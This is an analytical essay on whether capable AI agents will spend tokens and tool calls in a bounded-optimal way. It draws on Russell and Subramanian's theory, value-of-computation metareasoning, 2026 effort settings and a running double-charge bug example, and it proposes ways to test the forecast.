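# Bounded optimality as a forecast of how capable AI agents will spend computation

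## How AI agents spend computation

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can read files, run programs and act on the results. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that sometimes makes an online shop charge a customer twice. The agent can reason at length about the bug report before opening any files, or go straight to the payment code. It can read three files or sixty, and run the tests after every edit or once at the end. It also has to decide when to stop. It might hand over a fix that still leaves the double charge in place, or spend forty minutes rechecking a patch that was right the first time. Each of these choices uses computation that someone has to pay for.

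In the theory of rational agents, a program is bounded-optimal if it does as well as any program could on the same machine, over the tasks it meets. As a forecast, this standard implies that frontier agents will come to reason, read, test and stop roughly where a designer who knew the tasks and the price of computation would have wanted them to. One reason to expect this is that wasted computation costs money. But training may favour long or short output for reasons unrelated to its usefulness, and a habit that helped in training can persist on tasks where it no longer does. This matters for predicting agents from decision theory, because a theory of the best use of limited computation is little guide to an agent that acts from habit.

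### What the computation consists of

The usual measure of computation spent is the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. Customers pay for both the tokens they send to a model and the tokens in its response, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The programmer Simon Willison, who tracks the prices, lists it at 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026), so a token the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads.

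Much of what a current model writes is never shown to the customer. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate reasoning trace, a text that works through the task step by step, before the answer. It warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. According to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, the company hides the raw trace but bills it as output, and the trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. In a sample bill from an earlier version of the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning.

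Models acquire this behaviour through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more frequent. The checker can be a symbolic algebra package for mathematics, and a compiler or tests for code. Raschka describes the recipe that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its model R1. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, with a further reward for the right format. The reasoning trace itself was neither rewarded nor penalized, so a correct answer after 500 tokens of reasoning received the same reward as one after 20,000. The recipe on its own therefore gives a model no incentive to be brief, except to finish within the length limit. Companies can add such an incentive, and those that offer adjustable reasoning have to train for it in some way.

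A harness turns a reasoning model into an agent. It is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. When the model requests a file, the harness opens it and puts the contents into the next call. The harness also sends the history, because the model works only from the text it receives. A demonstration script on Anthropic's documentation page *Steering thinking* shows how the input grows as a result. The script asks three short questions in a row about the same passage of a novel. Each question itself adds only a dozen or so tokens, but the input grows from 3,561 tokens to 4,608 and then to 6,252, because each request contains the passage and every earlier question and answer.

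Cost therefore rises with the length of each reply and with the number of calls. If the history starts at H tokens and each call adds g more, n calls read nH + gn(n − 1)/2 tokens in all, and the second term grows with the square of n. Companies reduce this cost by caching the processed history and charging less to reread it. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Willison gives a price of 0.40 dollars per million cached tokens, a twentieth of the normal input price.

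The following example uses those prices and invented token counts. The bug-fixing agent starts with a history of 10,000 tokens, and each call adds 2,000. The model writes 800 of these, and the tools return the other 1,200. The cached column assumes the cache holds everything the harness has already sent.

| Calls | Tokens read | Reading, no cache (dollars) | Reading, with cache (dollars) | Writing (dollars) |
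|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 580,000 | 4.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 1,960,000 | 15.68 | 1.45 | 1.28 |

Doubling the number of calls doubles the cost of writing but multiplies the cost of reading by 3.4 without a cache and by 2.4 with one. The cost of opening a file therefore depends on when the agent opens it. A long file added to the history at the second call is read again in every later call, so an agent that counted only the immediate cost would read too much too early. Earlier reasoning can also add to the cost of later calls. Anthropic bills thinking from earlier turns as input for as long as it stays in the history, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models carry available reasoning from earlier turns forward by default, whereas its older models dropped it.

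### Who decides how much

No single party sets the total. The user's main control is the effort setting, a choice such as low, medium or high that guides how much the model thinks. Anthropic's guide to the setting, *Effort*, calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Anthropic's model Claude still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than it would at high effort. The setting also affects everything the model writes outside the trace, so at lower levels Claude makes fewer tool calls and combines several operations into one. For the bug, a lower setting can therefore mean that the agent thinks less beforehand, reads fewer files and runs fewer tests.

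The same request can cost much more at a higher effort level. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort, 17.70 at xhigh, the next level up, and 88.71 at max. If output makes up nearly the whole bill, the model used about 2,900 tokens at high and 22,000 at max. The ratio is weak evidence because there was only one drawing per level.

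A router chooses which model, or which mode of a model, will answer a request, so the user doesn't have to. OpenAI's GPT-5 shipped with one in 2025. According to *The Thinking Dial*, an article in the newsletter AI Central, it sorted queries into those that needed a quick reply and those that needed deeper reasoning. A router has to judge difficulty from the request alone. That may be enough for a factual question, but a request like "Fix the double charge" could need a one-line change or a week's work, and the wording doesn't show which.

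The harness has more information because it can monitor the run as it happens. It can set a default effort level. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*, the company's coding harness, Claude Code, ran Opus 4.7 at xhigh by default, although the same model called directly defaults to high. The harness can also impose a hard cap on the output of each call. OpenAI warns that a model may reach such a cap while still reasoning, in which case the customer pays for the trace and gets no answer. Anthropic points out that each request in a loop of tool calls has its own cap, so the cap does not limit the run as a whole. For whole runs, Anthropic offers a task budget, an advisory token allowance for the full loop that the model can use to regulate itself.

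A harness can also vary the effort from step to step. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to planning steps and a phrase that discourages deliberation to routine confirmations. Changing the effort setting itself between steps used to invalidate the cache. When the script about the novel lowers the effort from medium to low in its third request, for example, the service has to process the whole history again. On a long run, lowering the effort to save money could therefore raise the bill. Several recent Claude models accept a change of effort for a single message without invalidating the cache.

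Within these limits, the model decides when to end its reasoning trace, which tool to call next and when the job is finished. Anthropic describes Claude's thinking as adaptive, meaning that on each request the model assesses whether reasoning would improve the answer and may skip it, even at the highest settings. Anthropic also reports that in a loop of tool calls, most of the reasoning typically happens in the first request after new user input, and that thinking per request tends to shrink as the conversation grows longer. Either pattern could be sensible, since a plan made at the start may settle most later steps and a longer history makes each further call use more computation. Either could equally be a habit that fails when the important information arrives late. For example, if the agent finds the decisive clue to the double charge in a log file it opens at call thirty, it should do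 its reasoning at that call.

### From o1 to the settings of late 2026

Adjustable reasoning is recent. Raschka recounts that OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models popular after its release in late 2024, and that DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later with a published training recipe. At first, users had to switch to a separate model for reasoning. AI Central credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with combining quick answers and long deliberation in one model, with a thinking budget that the customer set in tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro also let customers set a soft limit, between 128 and 32,768 tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Thinking*. Named levels later replaced these numeric budgets. Google introduced its levels with Gemini 3, and *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) presented them as a simplification. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6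 introduced adaptive thinking, with four effort levels as an override.

By November 2026 the large companies offer similar effort settings. OpenAI lists seven possible values (none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max), and each model supports some of them. A separate "pro" mode does more work on a request at any given effort level, and OpenAI charges for all of it. Anthropic has five levels, from low to max, with high as the default on most models and medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Google Cloud, Gemini 3.8 Flash has low, medium and high and defaults to medium. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to outside programmers on 10 November (*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers*, 2026), and it has the same three levels, according to NewsBricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026). Tinfoil, a company that hosts open-weight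 models (those whose parameters anyone can download), notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 always reason and default to max.

Users are losing the option to turn off reasoning in top-end models. OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject a request for no reasoning. Google Cloud does not offer the minimal level on Gemini 4 models, and Anthropic keeps adaptive thinking permanently on for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The Claude models can still answer a simple question without a reasoning trace, but the model now decides when to do so. As users lose this control, more depends on how well the model decides when to think.

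The same effort level can produce different amounts of thinking in different models. Anthropic says, for example, that the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 are calibrated differently from those of Claude Sonnet 5. Defaults also change between models. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* records that OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium, while GPT-5.1 defaulted to no reasoning. GPT-5.5 returned to medium. Companies define these labels themselves, so anyone comparing how two models spend computation has to count tokens rather than rely on both being set to "medium".

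The companies do not claim that their settings produce the right amount of computation. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells customers that high effort already provides most of the gain in capability, that max often adds only a small gain over xhigh, and that they should test every level on their own tasks before choosing one. For the older Opus 4.7, it also warns that max can lead to overthinking on some tasks, meaning that the model keeps reasoning after the benefit no longer justifies the extra computation. Anthropic sells these models and gives no measurements to support this advice. Still, if a model always stopped at the right point for a known price of computation, users would have little to adjust except that price.

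### How much, and about what

An agent can use the right amount of computation but spend it on the wrong things. Suppose two runs on the double-charge bug each use 60,000 tokens (these numbers are also invented). In the first, the agent spends 45,000 tokens finding out how the second charge arises and 15,000 writing and testing the fix. In the second, it settles on the first plausible cause after 5,000 tokens and spends the other 55,000 polishing and rechecking a patch for a fault that doesn't exist. The output tokens cost the same in both runs, and the effort setting may be the same too, but the runs differ in what the agent thinks about. Bounded optimality requires an agent to choose well both how much to think and what to think about.

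Most of what companies publish bears on the first question. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. According to a figure relayed by IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor with 22% fewer output tokens on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test built from projects in consulting, finance and design. These results are in the direction the forecast predicts, but a model can also achieve them by knowing more and so needing fewer steps, without allocating its computation any better than before. Distinguishing the two explanations requires examining which steps in a run received the tokens and what those tokens changed.

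There is no setting for the second question either. Effort changes the mix somewhat. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search or a check in long agent prompts, though a careful engineer might not cut those first. The user can, however, describe the goal. OpenAI advises customers to treat effort as a tuning knob, and for agentic work to define what counts as done and how the model should verify it. For the double charge, that might be a test that reproduces the second payment and fails until the fault is fixed. Such a test gives the agent a reason to look for the cause first and a clear point at which to stop, when it would otherwise have to judge for itself how much another thousand tokens would help.

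## Bounded optimality and the value of computation

In 1968 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a chess program should choose which lines of play to examine by how much examining each one is likely to improve its move, as Hay, Russell and colleagues recount in *Selecting Computations* (2012). Later work produced two ideas that are easy to confuse. The value of computation is a property of a single piece of thinking, such as opening one more file or writing another thousand tokens, while bounded optimality is a property of a whole program. An agent can do well by one standard and badly by the other. The forecast concerns bounded optimality.

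### Four standards of rationality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian set out four standards a designer might hold an agent to.

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given what the agent has observed so far. Such an agent would fix the double charge the moment it read the bug report. Real agents need time to compute which action to take, so none of them meets this standard outside trivial environments.

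Calculative rationality is a weaker standard. The agent must return the action that was best when it started thinking, however long that takes. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game meets this standard, although it may need 10⁵⁰ times longer than the game allows and will lose on time. Similarly, a bug-fixing agent that meets it reads every file and log the company owns before changing the code.

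Metalevel rationality takes into account the time spent thinking. For each decision, the agent must find the best combination of computations and final action. Good called this type II rationality. On the double-charge bug, the agent would open exactly those files that are most worth the time it takes to read them. Russell and Subramanian point out that working out which computations are worthwhile also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem.

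Bounded optimality avoids the regress by comparing whole programs instead of ways of reaching a single decision. The time a program spends choosing what to compute counts against it like the rest of its running time. Eric Horvitz used the term in 1987, and Russell and Subramanian later gave it a precise definition.

### The best program for a machine

Their definition starts with a machine M and the set L of all programs that M can run. A program l, running on M, takes in observations and produces actions, and while it is still thinking its action is to do nothing. The environment E responds and passes through a series of states. A utility function U scores that whole series, so a slow program loses utility through whatever happens while it thinks. The designer may expect many environments, each with a probability p(E). The value of a program is then its average score:

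V(l, M) = Σ p(E) × U(the history that l produces on M in E)

A program is bounded-optimal if no other program in L has a higher value:

l* = argmax V(l, M), over all l in L

Perfect rationality maximizes the same average, but over every possible way of matching actions to observations, including those that no program on M could produce in time. Restricting the choice to L guarantees that a solution exists. As Russell explains in *Defining Intelligence* (2017), a machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite set of programs, and one of them, or a small group of equivalent ones, does better than the rest. The set can still be enormous. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2²⁶ bits to fill, which allows 2 to the power 2²⁶ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. One or more of these has the best expected score at tournament chess, but Russell and Subramanian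 say they cannot yet identify which.

The definition has three inputs, and applying it to a language-model agent requires a decision about each. On the natural reading, the machine is the chips and the fixed design of the neural network, and the program is the trained parameters. The harness could belong to either. If it is part of the machine, the best program is the best one possible with the tools and memory the harness supplies, but if it is part of the program, a poorly designed harness makes the program suboptimal. The utility function has to include the token bill as well as the quality of the result. It is the designer's utility function, and the agent need not represent it.

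Russell and Subramanian could identify the best program for very simple machines. Their machine has several decision procedures, each with a run time t and a quality q, which is the average reward from acting at once on its recommendation. In one of their examples, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If there is a fixed deadline, the best program always runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With a deadline of 6 seconds, that is the second procedure. If each second instead reduces the reward by a fixed amount c, the best program always runs the procedure with the highest q − ct. When c is 0.05, that is the third procedure, with 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. In both cases the designer chooses the procedure in advance, so the program doesn't have to decide how long to compute.

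When the deadline is uncertain, the best program may run a quick procedure first and a slower one afterwards, so that it has a result to act on if time runs out. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads postcodes on letters and has to finish each letter before the next arrives. When about six letters arrived per minute, the best sequence of procedures did about 7% better than the best single procedure on the same hardware.

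### A more forgiving version

Strict bounded optimality is fragile because a program is no longer optimal once somebody finds a way to save one instruction. Computer scientists who study algorithms ignore differences this small. They care about how running time grows, such as whether the time to sort a list grows with the square of its length or more slowly. Russell and Subramanian feared that the strict standard would allow few general results, so they introduced asymptotic bounded optimality, which also ignores such small differences.

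A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if a fixed speed-up of the machine would make up for all its faults. Let kM be the machine M made k times faster, and let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest score that l gets on M in any environment of complexity n. The condition is that there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

In a second version, the average score takes the place of the worst one and n₀ disappears.

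This slack makes it possible to build a program that copes with any time pressure. It runs the best program for a deadline of one unit, then those for two, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. If the best specialized program for a task needs t units, the general program may have to complete a run of nearly 2t units, after earlier runs that took nearly 2t more in total. On a machine four times faster, it therefore has an answer at least as soon as the specialized program would.

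The same slack makes the asymptotic version a weak forecast of how agents will spend tokens. An agent that wrote four times as many tokens as it needed on every task could meet the definition with k = 4. Under the worst-case condition, it could also waste any number of tokens on tasks simpler than n₀, where long reasoning traces would annoy users most. A forecast of token costs has to use the strict standard or state how far short of it an agent may fall.

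### What one more computation is worth

Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of computation in their book *Do the Right Thing* (1991). Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarizes the argument. Let α be the action the agent would take if it stopped now, and let α_S be the action it would take after a further computation S. The value of S is the improvement in the action minus the cost of the time:

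V(S) = U(α_S) − U(α) − TC(|S|)

Here |S| is the duration of S and TC converts duration into utility. The agent doesn't know the result of S in advance, so it has to use the expected improvement. A computation that could not change the action has no benefit. For instance, once the agent has a correct patch, writing another paragraph to confirm it costs money without improving the patch.

The subtraction assumes that the two kinds of utility can be separated and added. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) gives a similar formula for that case. Separation requires that a delay lower utility by the same amount whichever action follows. The double charge might not meet this condition. If the shop can cancel the duplicate payments only before midnight, an hour of thinking at eleven o'clock rules out cancelling but doesn't affect the other options.

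A second complication is that most computations don't lead straight to an action. An agent that reads a file may learn only which file to read next. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for the computation this takes.

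This turns metareasoning, which is deciding what to think about, for how long and when to stop, into a planning problem of its own. Hay and colleagues write it as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a sequence of choices with uncertain results. In an ordinary process of this kind the actions are moves in the world. In the metalevel decision problem they are computations, plus one action that means "stop". The state is the list of results so far. Each computation costs c, and stopping yields the expected utility of whichever option then looks best. If the agent performs N computations and μᵢ is its final estimate of option i, a rule for choosing computations has the value

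E[max μᵢ − cN]

In Callaway and colleagues' paper, an emergency manager faces such a problem. A tornado is approaching several cities, and she has to decide which to evacuate. Each computation is a slow, noisy simulation of the damage to one city, so she must choose which simulations to run and when to act.

Hay and colleagues proved that the expected number of computations under the best rule is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, where perfect information means learning at once what every option is worth. For example, if perfect information about a bug is worth 20 dollars and output tokens cost 40 dollars per million, an optimal agent would write at most 500,000 tokens on average.

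The limit applies to the average, not to each run. Hay and colleagues describe an agent choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. The agent can simulate the second option as often as it likes, but each simulation slightly reduces its final reward. Only the difference between successes and failures matters. If the results keep alternating, the agent keeps returning to its starting position, where simulating was the right choice, so it should continue. An optimal agent can therefore lose more reward to simulation than the decision is worth. One very long reasoning trace is thus poor evidence of overthinking, and a high average over many similar tasks is much better evidence.

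### Two unknown bits

An example with invented numbers shows how to calculate the value of a computation. Option A is worth 10. Option B is equally likely to be worth 18 or 0, so it is worth 9 on average. An agent that acts at once takes A and gets 10. An agent that learns B's value first takes B when it is worth 18 and A otherwise, for an average of (18 + 10)/2 = 14. Learning B's value therefore gains 4 on average, so it is worthwhile if the resources it uses are worth less than 4.

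Now let B's value depend on two unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. B is worth 18 if the bits agree and 0 if they differ. After learning one bit, the agent still has no idea whether they agree, so B is still worth 9 on average and the agent would still take A. Learning one bit alone therefore gains nothing. Learning both gains 4, as before, so it is worthwhile if computing each bit lowers the agent's payoff by less than 2.

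The obvious shortcut is to treat each computation as if it were the last. Hay and colleagues call such a rule myopic. It performs the computation with the highest immediate gain after subtracting the penalty for computing, and stops when no computation has a positive net gain. In the two-bit problem, learning the first bit brings no immediate gain, so the rule stops at once if the penalty is above zero. With a penalty of 1 per bit, it misses a net gain of 2. If the agent already knows one bit, the rule works perfectly, because learning the other brings an immediate gain of 4.

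Looking further ahead helps, but a rule that looks a fixed number of steps ahead can still stop too early. If B is worth 18 when an even number of ten bits are 1, learning the first nine bits gains nothing and learning the tenth gains 4. Learning all ten is worthwhile if the penalty per bit is below 0.40, but a rule that looks nine steps ahead would stop before learning any.

The double-charge bug could have the same structure. The shop's log records when the shop sent each payment request, and the payment company's log records when each request arrived. Either log alone may not reveal the cause, but together they show whether the shop sent the request twice or the payment company processed it twice. An agent that opened a log only if reading that log alone would change its patch would open neither.

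Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic rule performs another computation, the optimal rule does too. Myopia can therefore make an agent stop thinking too early, but not too late. An agent that overthinks must do so for some other reason, such as overestimating what more thinking will gain or acting as if tokens cost less than they do.

The shortcut does more harm on some problems than on others. Callaway and colleagues note that it is optimal when each computation improves the decision less than the one before. Russell and Wefald tested it on the board game Othello in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989). They concluded that the assumption behind it was "untenable in general", but their program using it soundly beat a standard search method with the same evaluation of positions, while examining significantly fewer positions.

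How well the myopic rule, which looks only one step ahead, works also depends on the penalty for each computation. Callaway and colleagues studied an agent that can gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before it predicts which of two things will happen, and that gains 1 for a correct prediction and loses 1 for a wrong one. They trained a rule that estimates the value of a computation from a mixture of its immediate gain, the value of perfect information and the penalty. The trained rule came within about 5% of the best possible score at every penalty they tried, and it beat the myopic rule by 20% on average. When they fitted the same terms to the exact value of computation, perfect information had the most weight at the lowest penalty. At penalties of 0.1 or more, the immediate gain was enough on its own. A thousand tokens cost little compared with the value of most of the work that companies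 give to agents, so agents probably operate at low penalties, where the myopic rule is least reliable.

Choosing what to think about is also difficult because the ranking of computations can change with the value of the other options. In an example from Hay and colleagues, the first option is worth 1.5 or −1.5, the second is worth 1.75 or 0.25, and the third has a known value. Investigating either uncertain option reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. When the known option is poor, the agent should investigate the first option first. Learning that the second is worth only 0.25 would not change its choice, since 0.25 is still more than the first option's average of zero. When the known option is worth about 1, the agent should start with the second option, because learning that it is worth 0.25 would make the agent choose the known option instead. Whether an agent should read the logs before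 the code may likewise depend on whether the shop has a safe fallback, such as switching off the faulty payment method. If it does, always reading the same kind of file first will sometimes be a mistake. The same dependence arises on a larger scale when an agent divides one budget among several tasks.

### Why the best program may not calculate

An agent can be bounded-optimal without estimating the value of each computation, because making the estimate also takes computation. Suppose some tasks are the original problem, in which learning B's value gains 4, minus 1 for the computation. In other tasks, A is worth 20, so learning B's value can't help. Working out which kind of task the agent has subtracts 0.5 from its gain. The table compares two programs by their average gain over acting immediately. All the numbers are invented.

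| Share of tasks in which looking cannot help | Always look | First work out whether to look |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If the tasks are all alike, the fixed rule does better, and the calculation is pure overhead. The fixed rule still does better when one task in ten is different, even though it performs a computation whose value is −1 in that task. Calculation becomes worthwhile only when looking is useless in more than half the tasks. If these are the only programs the machine can run, the bounded-optimal agent in the first two rows never reasons about its own reasoning. In the second row, an observer who checked the agent's computations one at a time would find regular waste, but no available program could avoid it without losing more elsewhere.

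The losses in an unusual task can be far larger. Suppose running a safety check lowers utility by 1 but prevents a loss of 1,000 in one task out of 10,000. The check prevents an average loss of only 0.1 per task, so the best program leaves it out unless it can recognize the dangerous task by giving up less than 0.1 per task. Without the check, the program loses 1,000 when that task arrives, yet it is still the best program by the definition. Russell argues more generally in his 2017 essay that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, and that one can only ask which configuration will do best on average.

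A pattern of losses counts against the forecast if another program on the same machine would have avoided the losses, over the same mix of tasks, without losing as much elsewhere. A single blunder, even a serious one, therefore does not refute it. Showing that such a program exists is hard, since nobody can list all the programs. An easier test is to find one simple change, such as a cap on rechecking, that improves the average. If the machine could have run the changed program, the original was not optimal.

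Estimating the value of computation can still be part of a good program when tasks vary and mistakes are serious. A company can also use the estimate as a reward during training, so that the finished agent has good habits and doesn't need to calculate the value as it runs. How well such an agent performs depends on how closely its training tasks match the tasks it later meets. Bounded optimality is always relative to a task distribution, meaning which tasks occur and how often, so the best program for one distribution can be a poor one for another.

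### Satisficing and resource rationality

The economist Herbert Simon proposed a related idea in the 1950s. He argued that real decision-makers satisfice, meaning that they set an aspiration level, consider options one by one, and take the first that reaches it. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of a person who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. If the second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, the person may take it without looking at the other five.

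Bounded optimality is a standard for judging methods of deciding, such as satisficing. A satisficer can fall short of it by setting its aspiration level, the value at which it accepts an option, too high or too low. Suppose that the values of options are spread evenly between 0 and 10, that the supply of options is unlimited, and that each inspection reduces the agent's payoff by c. If the best option so far is worth r, one more inspection raises the best value found by (10 − r)²/20 on average, and the agent should stop when this falls below c. The right aspiration level is therefore 8 when c is 0.2 and 6 when c is 0.8. An agent that always held out for 8 would search too long when c is 0.8. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof by Caplin and colleagues (2011) that satisficing with an adjustable level is bounded-optimal for certain problems in which gathering information uses resources. An AI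 agent that satisfices is thus compatible with the forecast, provided that its aspiration level changes with the stakes and with the resources that further search would use.

Resource rationality is the application of bounded optimality to people. In Lieder and Griffiths's definition, the machine is a brain, and the programs are the minds that this brain could support. For a single decision, the resource-rational heuristic is the mental procedure h with the highest value of

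E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of the time and mental resources that h uses]

Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have usually solved this problem for people already, often with a simple rule. They don't expect people's rules to be perfect, because those processes have limits of their own.

Training would have to play the same part for an AI agent, and Russell and Subramanian prove a result about learning for their simple machine. If the learned procedures are at most ε worse than the best ones of the same length, and the estimates of their quality are off by at most δ, then with high probability the resulting program scores within ε + 2δ of the optimum. The proof assumes that the learner trains on the same mix of tasks it will later face, that the scores it learns from are the true utilities, and that run times and deadlines are known.

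Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a method for building models of the mind, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. The researcher specifies the task and the available mental operations, derives the best procedure, compares it with behaviour, and revises the assumptions if the two differ. This is a reasonable way to discover hidden limits but a risky way to test a forecast, because a researcher with enough freedom to choose assumptions can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Russell acknowledges the risk when he says of apparent human mistakes that "if you make enough assumptions" they follow from a well-designed program. An agent that rechecks a finished patch for forty minutes could be optimal for someone who fears a second double charge above everything else. Forecasters therefore have to specify the machine, the tasks and the penalty for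 using computation before they look at the behaviour.

Psychologists have calculated the optimum in at least one case. Bogacz and colleagues (2006) worked out how much evidence a person should collect in quick perceptual judgements, such as whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, to earn the most points per second. According to Lieder and Griffiths, people collect more evidence than this before deciding, whereas research on decision-making had often concluded that people think too little.

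## The forecast, the arguments for it and how to test it

Bounded optimality is a standard for designers. It becomes a forecast only when someone claims that real agents will meet it or come close. That claim can mean several things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

### Three strengths of the forecast

The explicit forecast is that capable agents will estimate the value of computation and act on the estimate. Before opening its sixty-first file, the agent working on the double-charge bug would estimate how likely that file is to change the patch and weigh this against the tokens needed to read it. The estimate might appear in the reasoning trace or only in the network's internal activity.

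The as-if forecast covers only the agent's behaviour. The agent reads, tests and stops at about the points a good calculation would give, but it may do so out of trained habit rather than by calculating.

The directional forecast is weaker still. Under it, an agent adjusts how much it computes in the right direction when the price of computation, the stakes or the difficulty of the task changes, but the total may be far from optimal.

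The as-if forecast is the closest of the three to bounded optimality. The best program may not estimate the value of computation at all, so an agent can be bounded-optimal while the explicit forecast is false. The explicit forecast can also be true of an agent that is not bounded-optimal. For example, an agent that writes "one more check won't take long" before each of forty checks is estimating the value of computation, but badly. The directional forecast, like the asymptotic version of bounded optimality, allows a great deal of waste.

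The directional forecast is the easiest to test, because a researcher only has to change one thing and count tokens, but the right direction is not always obvious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a success is worth 10 points, each token subtracts 0.001 points, and the chance of success after t tokens is 1 − exp(−t/d), where d measures difficulty. The improved chance of success from one more token is then worth 10 × exp(−t/d)/d points, and the agent should stop when that gain falls to 0.001.

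| Difficulty d | Best number of tokens | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,303 | 90% |
| 3,000 | 3,612 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 3,466 | 50% |
| 8,000 | 1,785 | 20% |
| 12,000 | 0 | 0% |

The optimal amount of effort rises with a task's difficulty and then falls. A researcher who assumed that an agent should always think longer about harder tasks would wrongly penalize it for giving up at the right time.

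### What has to be fixed in advance

Almost any amount of thinking is optimal under some assumption about its cost and value. Suppose fixing a bug is worth 10 dollars, an agent that spends t output tokens has a 1 − exp(−t/1000) chance of fixing it, and output tokens cost 40 dollars per million. The optimal agent stops after about 5,520 tokens. If a real agent stops after 2,000, a defender of the forecast can say that the customer hates waiting, so the true cost is 1,353 dollars per million tokens. If it stops after 9,000, the defender can say that the bug is in a payment system, so fixing it is really worth 324 dollars. Either defence might be true, but if people can choose between them after seeing the result, no result can count against the forecast.

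A defender of the forecast can also explain away apparent waste by making assumptions about the machine or the task distribution. For example, the harness might cut off long search results, so that rereading files was the best any program could do, or the agent might usually meet bugs for which a fortieth check is worthwhile. A testable forecast therefore fixes the value of success, the price of computation, the machine and the tasks in advance.

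This is a case of a general problem, which is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* proves this by choosing a function that ranks the history that actually happened above every other.

Small changes in the deadline or resources can also change which policy is best. In a toy example from *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026), a system receives four blocks of text over a few seconds, then a question, and must answer half a second later. It can build a general index of the text, which takes 3.25 seconds of processing in all and always gives a correct answer on time. Or it can guess the question early and prepare for that one, which takes at most 2.75 seconds and succeeds when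 the guess is right, 60% of the time. Guessing is a mistake if 3.5 seconds of processing are available, but it is the best policy on Zhang's list if only 2.75 are, because there is too little time to build the index. Zhang advises experimenters to register the deadline and the resources before they begin.

The forecast can still be tested with one unknown if the agent faces several tasks. A researcher who doesn't know how much weight an agent gives to tokens can estimate that weight from its behaviour on one task and use it to predict its behaviour on the others. The forecast fails if no single weight fits all the tasks.

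To be testable, the forecast also needs a date and a margin of error. For example, someone might predict that by the end of 2027 the leading agents will score within 10% of the best result anyone can get by adding a stopping rule to the same model and harness. The test would use a published sample of 500 software repairs worth $10 each, with tokens charged at list prices.

### Three routes to convergence

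Why expect agents to get anywhere near the standard? One argument runs through selection by the people who buy and build agents:

1. The cost of computation reaches someone who chooses or modifies agents.
2. That person can tell useful computation from waste.
3. The possible saving is large enough to affect what they choose.

Another runs through training:

4. The training signal counts tokens as well as results, at roughly the right price.
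5. The training tasks resemble the tasks the agent later meets.
6. Training finds a good rule for spending tokens, and not merely a terser or wordier style.

The remaining argument relies on the agent's own reasoning, and can be called self-correction:

7. The agent can detect waste in its own work.
8. Its aims include the cost of that waste.
9. It can change how it works, and the change makes it better.

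Each route depends on all of its premises, but only one route has to succeed for the forecast to be true. Selection and training could make the as-if forecast true without any agent reasoning about tokens. Self-correction, if it works, would tend to make the explicit forecast true as well. Whether the cost affects buyers and whether training rewards using computation sparingly are questions about markets and methods. Self-correction depends on a more philosophical claim, that intelligence itself pushes an agent towards rationality.

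### Will capable agents make themselves rational?

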